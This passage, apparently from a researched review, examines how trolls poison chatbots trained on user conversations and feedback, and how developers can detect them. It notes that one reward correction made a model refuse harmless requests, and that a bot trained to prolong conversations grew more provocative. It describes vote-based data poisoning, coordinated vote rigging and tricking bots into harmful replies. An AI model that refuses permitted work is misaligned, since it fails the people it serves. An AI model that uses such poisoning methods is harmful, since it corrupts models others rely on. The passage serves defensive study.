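Suppose a user labels a message safe, and the model gives it a 0.45 probability of being unsafe. Then f is 0.55, and with a threshold of 0.5 the message would pass by itself. But if the user's other messages average only 0.2 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.375, and the software drops the message. If f is instead 0.45 but the user's other messages average 0.9, the score is 0.675, and the software keeps a message it would otherwise drop.

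With α = 1, the user's record has no effect and soft scoring becomes a per-example method. The paper says this happens at α = 0, which contradicts its formula. The slip may come from another version of the score, in which α multiplies the scores of the user's other messages.

### How well the methods worked

The table shows the final classifier's error rate in per cent. "Perfect removal" means that the researchers removed all the trolls' data, which they could do because they had created the trolls.

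| Method | Helpers only | Troll | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4 | 31 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Per-example removal | 5 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Per-user removal | 6 | 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 38 |
| Combined | 5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Soft scoring | 4 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

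Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. Per-example removal brought it down to 19% and the combined method to 12%. Even perfect removal left it at 8%, because the classifier then had only half as much data to learn from.

Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best holds only for those that also look at individual messages. Per-user removal alone never did better than per-example removal. It discards the correct labels from users who troll only some of the time, and keeps the wrong labels from any troll it misses.

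The combined method also removed a fair amount of good data. Against ordinary trolls, it caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed were troll examples. The classifier improved anyway, so losing good data did much less harm than keeping bad labels. Such losses probably matter less to a company with millions of conversations than in an experiment with 200 messages, provided that they don't fall mostly on one group of people.

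### Trolls who send only disguised abuse

None of the methods helped against gaslight trolls, who send only cleverly worded unsafe messages and label them all safe. The error rate was 21% with standard training and 28% with the combined method.

Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of any correctly labelled examples of disguised insults. Cross-validation depends on a model trained on data from the same users whose labels it checks. If half of that data consists of disguised insults marked safe, the model learns to classify them as safe, and its predictions match the trolls' labels. Its predictions may even contradict the labels of helpers who correctly mark something as unsafe. Per-example removal behaved roughly this way. It caught 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 71% of the examples it removed came from other users.

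That can't be the whole explanation, because per-user removal found 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples with no false alarms, yet had the highest error rate, at 38%. Perhaps the trolls it missed did more damage once the data set was smaller, or the mislabelled validation messages led the software to choose bad settings.

This failure matters a lot for chatbots, because most chat logs have no labels. A developer who trains a bot to imitate its users' messages is in effect treating every message as safe. The obvious remedy is to check the messages with a detector trained on separate, cleaner data that the trolls could not influence.

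### What BlenderBot 3's users wrote

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each reply and give a reason for a thumbs-down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues explain in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that the bot would learn from this feedback in large batches, not while people were talking to it. In its own *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI promised to filter out suspicious feedback or give it less weight, based on a user's behaviour across whole conversations.

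Crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be poor. They judged 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. The rest of the poor messages were mostly off topic or made no sense. Shuster and colleagues also found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, which is the pattern a user model relies on.

Ju and colleagues tested soft scoring on 527 messages from 81 of these conversations. For f, they used each message's score from a ready-made safety detector instead of cross-validation. For several values of α, soft scoring identified poor messages better than the detector's scores alone did. The sample was small, and "poor" included messages that were merely off topic, so this is modest evidence that user records help to find hate in particular.

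The share of hostile users also depends on publicity. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that people who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile than those who arrived after the bot had been in the news. Many of the later users wanted to discuss divisive politics, or Meta and its chief executive. A threshold set during a quiet test may therefore not suit the public launch.

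### Rude users with honest opinions

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They admit this cutoff is fairly arbitrary. By their summary, around 30% of participants had adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers found 23% of the human messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in standard ones.

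The feedback from the two groups differed much less. In standard conversations, crowdworkers approved of 92% of the replies that users had liked and 85% of those with no vote. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 81% and 77%. A like from a hostile user was thus weaker evidence of a good reply, but still evidence. The researchers think that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine.

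A developer should therefore estimate how far to trust a user's messages separately from how far to trust their votes. A single trust score would misjudge both a rude user who votes honestly and a polite one who persistently votes for prejudice.

### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train an improved bot, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained a reward model on users' votes, crowdworkers' judgements and existing safety data to predict whether people would call a reply good or bad. The reward model then labelled the bot's past replies. Further training with a method called the Cringe loss made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less so. The researchers did this three times. They also discarded replies labelled as good if the user had sent unsafe messages during the conversation.

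Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Public users liked 3.5% of the new bot's replies, up from 2.1% for the old one, and disliked them slightly less often. The crowdworkers' test used only conversations that had been harmless so far, so it doesn't show how the full-sized bot would respond to a persistently hateful user.

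Probably only a small part of this improvement came from spotting trolls. When the researchers removed users whose votes disagreed too often with a model's predictions, the accuracy of a reward model trained on votes rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgements reached 88.8%, and adding the cleaned votes raised that to 89.2%. Paying people to check about 23,000 messages evidently helped much more than scoring users.

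Experiments with a smaller version of the bot also show why a developer shouldn't train on every message. When the bot learned to imitate all the users' messages, its share of good replies, as judged by the reward model, fell from 83% to 79%. Learning from replies that the reward model had labelled raised the share to 90%, but didn't make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, 60% of its replies were safe, compared with 64% before. That share rose above 99% once the researchers added examples of changing the subject after an unsafe message. The bot then changed the subject too often, so they added examples of when not to.

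The hostile messages helped improve the detector. After the researchers trained it on crowdworkers' labels from the public conversations, its F1 score for unsafe messages in those conversations rose from 51 to 98. The first score understates the old detector's ability, because that detector had already filtered the bot's replies and the unsafe ones that remained were those it had missed. Still, the trolls' messages showed the researchers where the detector was weak, and they were safe to learn from because crowdworkers, rather than the trolls, had labelled them.

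### Trolls who agree with each other

Cross-validation assumes that most users are honest enough for a model to learn the truth from them. A large, organised group of trolls could break that assumption. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes having several users label each message and then working out statistically which users to believe. The idea comes from essay marking, where some examiners are stricter than others.

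Latent class analysis sorts messages into two groups using only users' answers, not the wording of the messages. It assumes that each user has a fixed probability of answering "safe" for each group. The software starts with a guess at these probabilities and works out which group each message probably belongs to. It then uses the result to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Finally, it treats the larger group as safe.

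A troll who nearly always lies is very informative under this method. Suppose 70% of messages are safe, two trolls each give the wrong label 95% of the time, and a helper is right 95% of the time. The trolls call a message safe and the helper calls it unsafe. If the message is safe, each of the three has given a label they would give only 5% of the time, and the probability of that is 0.05³, or about 0.0001. If it is unsafe, the probability of these three labels is 0.95³, or about 0.86. The message is therefore almost certainly unsafe, although a majority vote would accept it as safe.

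Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labelling each message. The method was highly accurate even when 90% of the users were trolls, as long as the trolls reversed 95% of their labels. It did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote, when the same number of trolls answered at random 95% of the time. Such trolls are right 52.5% of the time, so their labels contain almost no information.

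The result depends on trolls behaving the same way on every subject. A real group might label honestly on most subjects and lie only about one religion. Because the method gives each user the same probabilities for all subjects, such people would look like helpers who had made a few honest mistakes. The assumption that most messages are safe could also fail in a small batch of data. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with those of Ju and colleagues, so it isn't known which would work better against the same trolls.

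Each user also had to label about 20 messages, which few people would do without pay. Ilagan estimates that cross-validation would need a fifth as many.

### Newer ways of weighing users

Recent work has mostly moved from removing users to giving them different weights. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several studies that give each annotator a reliability score. The score is higher when the annotator's choices more closely follow the underlying quality of the replies.

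*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a method similar to Ilagan's to annotators who compare two chatbot replies. The method estimates how often each annotator chooses the better reply, and makes the chatbot learn more from comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With one common training method, this raised a Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most results improved, but a few got slightly worse. The annotators were judging helpfulness, not trolling, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to an attack.

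A more direct test comes from Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write notes about misleading posts and other users rate the notes. Its software already allows for political bias, by looking for notes that people with opposing views find helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a measure of how well each rater recognises quality. In simplified form:

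rating = overall average + rater's generosity + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's politics × note's politics) + noise

The existing system gives every rater a sensitivity of 1. The new version estimates it from the rater's record. Someone whose ratings follow only party lines gets a low sensitivity and has little influence on the estimate of a note's quality.

The researchers tested this by adding simulated attacks to 45 million real ratings. In each attack, groups of established raters gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other political side. The new version reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. That is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the damage remained because the software still counted the attackers' earlier honest ratings in their favour. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving recent behaviour more weight.

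*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) tested a similar change in behaviour among AI agents that write to a shared memory. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.667. One agent behaved well for 100 actions, then began adding contradictory content, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. The system detected the change, but only after the agent had added more bad entries, some of which other agents might already have read.

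Most of these methods express trust as a single number, which hides the reason for distrust. A careless rater and a malicious one could get the same low score, even though clearer instructions could help only the careless one. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of whether chatbots trust what their users tell them, distinguishes a user's ability, benevolence and integrity.

### New accounts and organised groups

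The simplest way for a troll to escape a bad record is to open a new account. In the earlier example, ten labels per user were enough to catch 95% of trolls while wrongly flagging 1% of helpers. If trolls use each account for only two labels, a rule with the same error rate for helpers catches only 36% of the trolls' accounts.

Honest users often have short records too. BlenderBot 3's users wrote about 11 messages per conversation, but only 19% of conversations contained any votes, and those averaged two or three. A developer could learn something about a person's messages from one conversation, but would need many conversations to judge their votes.

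The newer methods are also unreliable for people with few ratings. Goyal and colleagues estimated each rater's sensitivity twice, from separate halves of the record. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with extremely low reliability scores had simply labelled very few examples. A developer who treated these scores as proof of trolling would penalise newcomers.

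Trusting newcomers fully is also risky. Community Notes treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough evidence about them, and its software is designed to find notes that neutral people approve of. The safest choice is probably to give newcomers little influence at first and let it grow. This slows trolls, who have to behave well for a while on every account, but the chatbot then learns mainly from its most frequent users, whose tastes may differ from everyone else's.

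Groups with many accounts can defeat methods that look for unusual individuals. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) makes this point about a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Looking for accounts that act together works better, but removing their feedback may leave little to use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public reputation system for AI agents in which coordinated reviewers had mass-produced feedback. After the researchers removed the suspicious reviews, many agents had no valid feedback left. A chatbot developer in that position would have to pay for trustworthy labels or do without them.

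### Honest users who look like trolls

A user model often treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. This is its most serious flaw when the subject is hate, because people who disagree with the majority may understand a message better than the majority does.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how members of a group and outsiders rated content about that group. Outsiders found content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women more toxic than members of those groups did, and content about Asian people less toxic. If most of a system's users are outsiders, an Asian user who correctly reports slights that others miss would repeatedly disagree with the consensus, as would a Black user who marks friendly uses of a reclaimed slur as harmless. Chance and colleagues warn that separating members from outsiders isn't enough, because opinions also differ within each group.

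Some of this disagreement evidently comes not from misreading but from annotators noticing the same things in a post and setting different thresholds for calling it hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts that some annotators had called hateful and others merely offensive, and compared the words they had highlighted as reasons. Some pairs of annotators had highlighted exactly the same words but chosen different labels. On average, annotators who disagreed about the label overlapped in their highlighting about as much as those who agreed.

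*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested software for removing spammers, people who answer without care, from a set of safety ratings and a survey of crowdworkers. Earlier checks had already identified the spammers in both. The common methods often removed honest people with unusual opinions instead. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which can agree fairly well with the majority.

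The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators, because removing more moved the average rating further from the honest annotators' average. But spammers made up 15% and 19% of the annotators in the two data sets, so a developer who follows this advice will leave most of them in.

Even removing people for contradicting themselves can change the results a lot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filter may have corrected many bad verdicts or introduced many new ones. A developer should have people examine a sample of the reversed cases before trusting either set of verdicts.

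It is also unclear whether "troll" describes a lasting type of person. In an experiment reported in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) found that people were twice as likely to troll when they were in a bad mood and had seen others do it. On a large news site, mood and the surrounding discussion explained trolling better than a person's history did. Records can still be useful, since BlenderBot 3's offenders tended to reoffend, but these findings are a good reason not to let one bad evening count against somebody for years.

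A low score should also have limited consequences. If the developer only learns less from a user, a mistake does that person little harm, although many mistakes could still silence a minority. Blocking people or giving them worse answers because of their score would be much harder to justify, given how often these methods are wrong.

### The privacy cost

To build a user model, a developer has to connect a person's messages over time, and people tell chatbots many things they would not want collected. The BlenderBot 3 team asked users to agree to its terms, removed identifying details from the data it released, and let people untick a box to keep a conversation out of it. People who opt out supply no training data, so the developer doesn't need to score them. Ilagan acknowledges that users who are asked to check each other's labels may end up reading strangers' conversations.

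A developer can avoid keeping some of this material. The g in the soft score is an average, so the software can update it from a running total and a count, then delete the messages. But then nobody can recalculate the score when the detector improves, or check it when a user complains.

One simple alternative, which needs no lasting record, is to leave out every conversation in which the user triggered the safety classifier even once. Xu and colleagues offer a version of the BlenderBot data filtered this way. This is good for privacy but very strict. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 28% of harmless conversations with 11 user messages.

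Stricter identity checks would make it harder for trolls to open new accounts. But requiring a phone number or payment card would also tie every private conversation to a real person, including those of people asking for help because someone has threatened them. Deleting old records after a few months would reduce that risk and give people who once behaved badly a fresh start, but it would also clear the records of trolls who wait.

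## Training on conversations without learning the hate in them

After deciding how far to trust each user, a developer has to turn the users' conversations into training data. Large developers mostly do this in batches. They collect conversations for a while, train a new version of the model, test it and release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model behind ChatGPT in about a year.

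Hate can get in at every step.

| Step | How hate can get in | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The log stores hateful messages along with the rest | Score messages with a detector as they arrive |
| Consent | Trolls can agree to share their chats too | Limit how much one account contributes |
| Filtering | The detector misses polite hate | Have people read a sample of what got through |
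| Reading feedback | Users praise hateful replies and complain about refusals | Judge the reply separately from the user's reaction |
| Training | The model copies or favours a hateful reply | Give it a better reply to the same message |
| Testing | The tests contain no hateful conversations | Add some, and let a bad result stop the release |
| Release | Trial users like the new version for bad reasons | Read its replies as well as counting votes |
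| Rollback | The old model returns, but the bad data stay in the log | Clean the log before the next batch |

### Why batches are safer than live updates

A bot that learns live can pass on a user's hatred before anyone at the company has seen it. If the developer trains the bot in batches instead, they can inspect the data first, test the new version and keep the old one as a fallback. An organised group is also easier to spot in a month of conversations than in one message at a time. Trolls have to wait for the next release to find out whether they succeeded, which makes it harder for them to improve their methods and probably takes away much of the fun.

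Batching doesn't clean the data. The laboratory bots that Weeks and colleagues poisoned learned in batches and still became toxic. A bad batch also changes the bot for every user at once.

Researchers sometimes call training "online" when the model writes new replies during training and software scores them. The users' messages can still come from a fixed collection, so online training does not have to involve learning from live conversations.

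### Meta's pipeline

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, give a good example of a current pipeline in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They trained a model on WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's users had received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. This settles the question of consent, but the logs users agreed to share can still include hateful conversations.

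The researchers kept only the users' messages and had Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write new replies. This gives some protection against hate, because the model never imitates the users' sentences or ChatGPT's original replies. Users could still influence the training through their requests, complaints and tastes.

Few users say whether they liked a reply. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise, but in 26.5% the user tried again and hinted at what had been wrong. For instance, one user asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more, adding that they should be creative. In such cases Llama rewrote its first reply using the hint. The rewrite became the preferred reply and the original the rejected one.

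A language model also read each user's past messages and summarised, in up to five points, how that person liked the assistant to respond. Jin and colleagues call this summary a persona.

They then trained Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

m = β [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

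Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, given the conversation and the persona, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The number β controls how far the model may move from that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the preferred reply becomes twice as likely while the rejected one becomes half as likely, m rises to log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula doesn't measure whether a reply is hateful, so training makes a hateful reply more likely if it is labelled "preferred".

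The researchers also tried a version that doesn't require a complaint. Llama generated 64 replies to a request, and a reward model, given the persona, rated them. The highest- and lowest-rated replies formed the pair.

### Meta's filters

Jin and colleagues list all their filters. From the conversations they removed:

- prompts that were not in English
- a common template for generating image prompts
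- users with fewer than three conversations or more than 100
- conversations of more than ten turns
- users who gave no meaningful feedback, as judged by a language model

They then discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original reply. They also dropped pairs in which the rejected reply was short or scored very badly, or in which the two scores were far apart, because such pairs tend to come from unclear requests.

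None of these filters looks for hateful content. The closest thing to a check is that Llama is instructed, when rewriting, to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise". Comparing the rewrite's score with the original's is also meant to keep out harmful follow-ups, but the score depends partly on the persona. If the persona records that a user enjoys contempt for immigrants, a contemptuous rewrite might well score higher. The main barrier is then Llama's earlier safety training, which probably works better against open slurs than against politely worded prejudice.

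After training, Llama's replies beat ChatGPT's original ones in 52% of comparisons judged by OpenAI's o3 model, up from 32.5% before. The share was 55% when the trained model also read the user's persona before answering. Ten human judges also clearly preferred the trained models to the original Llama. Without quality filtering, the gain shrank from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5.

The tests covered personal fit, following instructions and reasoning, but not whether the new model was more willing to join in with hate. A developer who copied this pipeline would have to add both a hate filter and a test for that willingness.

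### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to train a reward model directly on users' reactions. A language model sorted the follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose the neutral level when it was unsure. After dropping the neutral cases, the researchers had about 186,000 replies labelled from 1 (rejected) to 4 (satisfied).

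WildReward estimates the probabilities that a reply's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, then adds them to 1 to get the reply's score. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. Training Llama 3.1 with these scores raised its average on six standard tests from 58.1 to 62.6.

Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and correct about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. On a test with sensitive requests, the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored the refusal above the harmful answer 90.4% of the time with the correction, compared with 28.5% without it.

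The same correction made WildReward worse on harmless requests, where it scored the helpful answer above a refusal 72% of the time, compared with 97% without the correction. Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement and say little about this decline, but a chatbot trained on these scores could easily learn to refuse harmless requests.

The correction also finds only unfair complaints about refusals, not undeserved praise for harmful replies, and other parts of the pipeline could extend that praise to more replies. WildReward counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. It also treats a reply that got a neutral reaction as a positive example if the user praised something similar within two turns, which added about 12,000 examples. A user who praised one hateful reply and kept talking about the same group could therefore cause several hateful replies to be labelled as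 good.

### Why approval is a poor guide

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides direct evidence that users praise some replies they shouldn't. The researchers sampled messages from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. From each they drew 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them all for toxicity with Perspective API. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones.

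The researchers read some of these conversations and found that users tended to praise the bot for not refusing an inappropriate request. In one, the user tricked the bot into a harmful reply and then praised it. Many of the praised requests in LMSYS were similar attempts, perhaps because people visit that site to test chatbots. In WildChat, however, the praised requests were on average the best written.

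This evidence is modest because the difference was small, the scores are for the users' requests rather than the bots' replies, and the software that found the praise made many mistakes. It is still a good reason not to treat every thumbs-up as a sign of a good reply.

Less direct signs of approval can be worse. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used conversations with Meta's BlenderBot to predict how people would react to a reply. Their bot wrote 20 possible replies and sent the one with the best predicted reaction. The table gives the percentage of its replies that a language model judged controversial or unfriendly.

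| What the bot aimed for | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original bot) | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Any answer at all | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| An answer of at least 20 words | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Provoking people is an effective way to keep them talking. Crowdworkers preferred the bot trained to elicit long answers over the original by 12 percentage points, although it was unfriendly more often. Training a bot to elicit joy worked much better here, but it would probably fail with users who enjoy hateful jokes.

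Complaints are more useful than praise, at least for correcting mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), two models revised replies from real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the user's complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. These figures are rather uncertain because the automatic check of whether revisions fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human check.

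They also found that AI judges often overlook the benefit. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that complaints are useless.

Before testing, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model's answer was yes for only 47.9% of complaints. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that personal taste shouldn't change the recipe for other people. The researchers didn't design this question to catch hate, but it would be sensible to use it for that too, because a user who wants a joke to be crueller about some religion is also expressing a personal taste.

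### How many votes it takes to change a model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, a study led from MIT, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a few malicious votes can influence a model even among thousands of honest ones, though developers often assume they won't. They simulated an attacker who could write prompts and vote on the replies, like any other user, but could not edit the replies or the training data. They then trained small open models, with about 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback.

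When 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, one model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% when the attacker supplied only 100 examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so such a test would not have revealed the attack.

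The effect was mostly weaker when the model answered in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but the false facts and news appeared only with far more malicious feedback. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the model's answers were affected. Most of these experiments used KTO, a method that learns from single votes. With DPO, the false claims appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this effect comparable to KTO's, but it looks much smaller.

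The researchers did not test the attack with hateful content. It might work, because the attack was most effective when it strengthened something the model could already do, and most models have been trained on plenty of hateful text. But a well-trained chatbot would usually refuse to write the hateful reply, which would leave the attacker with nothing to vote for. Commercial chatbots may also have protections that the researchers could not examine.

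The simplest defence is to limit how many votes each account can contribute to a batch. If the limit is five, an attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 200 votes. The limit should have little downside for the developer, because feedback from many people is more useful. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from the same amount of data from ten users, and Peng and colleagues also found that more users made a better reward model. Meta's pipeline sets a loose limit by excluding people with more than 100 conversations, although the purpose was to remove automated traffic.

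### Deleting toxic examples or replacing them

Filtering worked fairly well when Weeks and colleagues tested it against trolls who did not try to evade it. Cheruvu and colleagues found it inadequate in a harder test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on ordinary conversations mixed with toxic ones. In one data set, 30% of the examples were openly offensive. In the other, 10% were toxic in subtler ways, with replies that agreed with something toxic, expressed a prejudice or ignored signs that a person was in danger.

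The Optimus defence starts with a detector that needs no labelled examples. The detector shows a conversation to a safety-trained language model and asks whether writing the next turn is safe. Optimus flags the conversation if the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5. On a test in which half the conversations were toxic, the best versions averaged an F1 score of 90, compared with 75 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 70 for Perspective API.

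When Optimus flags a conversation, it keeps the earlier turns and replaces the toxic reply, either with a standard apology or with a kind reply that another language model writes for that conversation. The chatbot trains on this repaired data, then goes through a round of DPO with the replacements as the preferred replies and the toxic originals as the rejected ones.

The table shows what percentage of the chatbot's replies in toxic conversations were toxic, using the replies written to fit the conversation. Each data set has one column for Optimus's own detector and one for Perspective API.

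| Training method | Offensive data, own detector | Offensive data, Perspective | Subtle data, own detector | Subtle data, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.8 | 50.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Delete flagged examples | 28.2 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| Replace flagged replies | 7.1 | 14.9 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| Replace them, then use DPO | 1.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Train on clean data only | 8.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

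Replacing toxic replies worked much better than deleting them. A likely reason is that deletion leaves the chatbot with no examples of a good answer to a hateful message, while it still learns bad answers from the toxic replies that the detector missed. Even with the weaker detector, the full method produced a chatbot that was less toxic than one never trained on the poisoned data.

Training took about twice as long (2.5 hours instead of 1.2), and the chatbot became slightly worse at predicting what people say in ordinary conversations.

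Optimus also did well when a chatbot was retrained periodically on its users' conversations and the trolls tried to evade the filter. Without a defence, 55% of the chatbot's replies in toxic conversations were toxic. The earlier filter reduced this to 18%, and Optimus reduced it to less than 1%.

The claim that Optimus tolerates an extremely poor detector holds only for some kinds of toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues weakened the detector so that it caught only 15% of one kind of subtle toxicity at a time. When it mostly missed prejudiced opinions or signs of danger, the chatbot's overall rate of toxic replies stayed at 14% or below. When it mostly missed replies that agreed with toxic statements, the rate was 46%, not much better than the 60% without a defence. Such replies were the most common kind in the data, and they are what a chatbot learns from users who want it to share their hatred.

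The true rates may also be higher, since the classifier that counted toxic replies missed about 40% of them in its own test.

### Looking inside the model

A text-based detector can miss training examples that damage a model's character without containing anything offensive, such as the insecure code that led to emergent misalignment. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced another way to find such examples using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Software can measure how far an example would push the model along the vector for a bad trait, and flag the example.

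For hateful chat logs, this could be a useful second check after an ordinary detector, because a polite argument for excluding a group might push the model towards malice without containing any suspicious words. But it requires a vector for the right trait. A vector for flattery might miss a racist joke, and even a vector for malice might miss a prejudice, since a chatbot can repeat one without any general malice.

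*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits and found that the directions representing them in a model's activations form early in pretraining, the stage when the model first learns from huge amounts of text. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed a trait but did not erase its direction. Most of the suppression happened during direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the same holds for hostility, a well-behaved chatbot is still capable of it, and careless training on chat logs could bring it back.

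### The case for keeping some toxic data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against removing toxic text from the start, though doing so may seem best if later training only suppresses toxicity. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added different amounts of text from the message board 4chan, up to 25%.

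Models trained on more 4chan text recognised toxic language better, but their own writing was also more toxic. However, when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity as they generated text, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan became less toxic than the one trained on none. Beyond a certain amount, toxicity rose again. Li and colleagues went up to 25% 4chan text to make sure they found this turning point, and don't recommend using that much.

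Their explanation is that a model which has rarely seen toxic language has no clear concept of it. They measure this with "entanglement", the largest overlap between one concept's direction and any other's:

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for all j ≠ i

Each direction v has length 1, so if the directions for toxicity and sadness overlap by 0.8, reducing toxicity by one unit also changes sadness by 0.8 units, and the model may lose the ability to discuss grief. In a very small test model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. They did not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, but simple classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average at detecting toxicity from the models' internal activity after the models were trained on 4chan.

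An earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, also found that filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most question answering.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the best argument for filtering training data, but the argument applies to biological threats rather than toxicity. Models trained without text related to biological threats stayed ignorant of the subject, even when somebody later tried to train the knowledge back in. Filtering did not give similarly lasting protection against toxicity. The researchers suspect this is because being toxic, unlike building a weapon, requires no precise knowledge. They also note an earlier finding that harmful training data sometimes led to safer models.

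The two studies therefore disagree less than it might seem. Both give reasons to doubt that removing all toxic text from pretraining makes a chatbot reliably polite. But Li and colleagues tested models that were tiny by current standards, and the benefit they found depends on steering the model afterwards. Used without steering, their 4chan-trained model would be more toxic, which is a serious risk if the developer lets other people download it.

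None of this supports training a chatbot to imitate the hateful replies in its chat logs. Pretraining teaches a model what people write, while fine-tuning on conversations teaches it how to reply. Developers can keep hateful messages as examples of what the bot may face if each is paired with a good reply, as in Optimus. They can also use the messages to train detectors, as Meta did with those from trolls who talked to BlenderBot.

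### Testing, release and rollback

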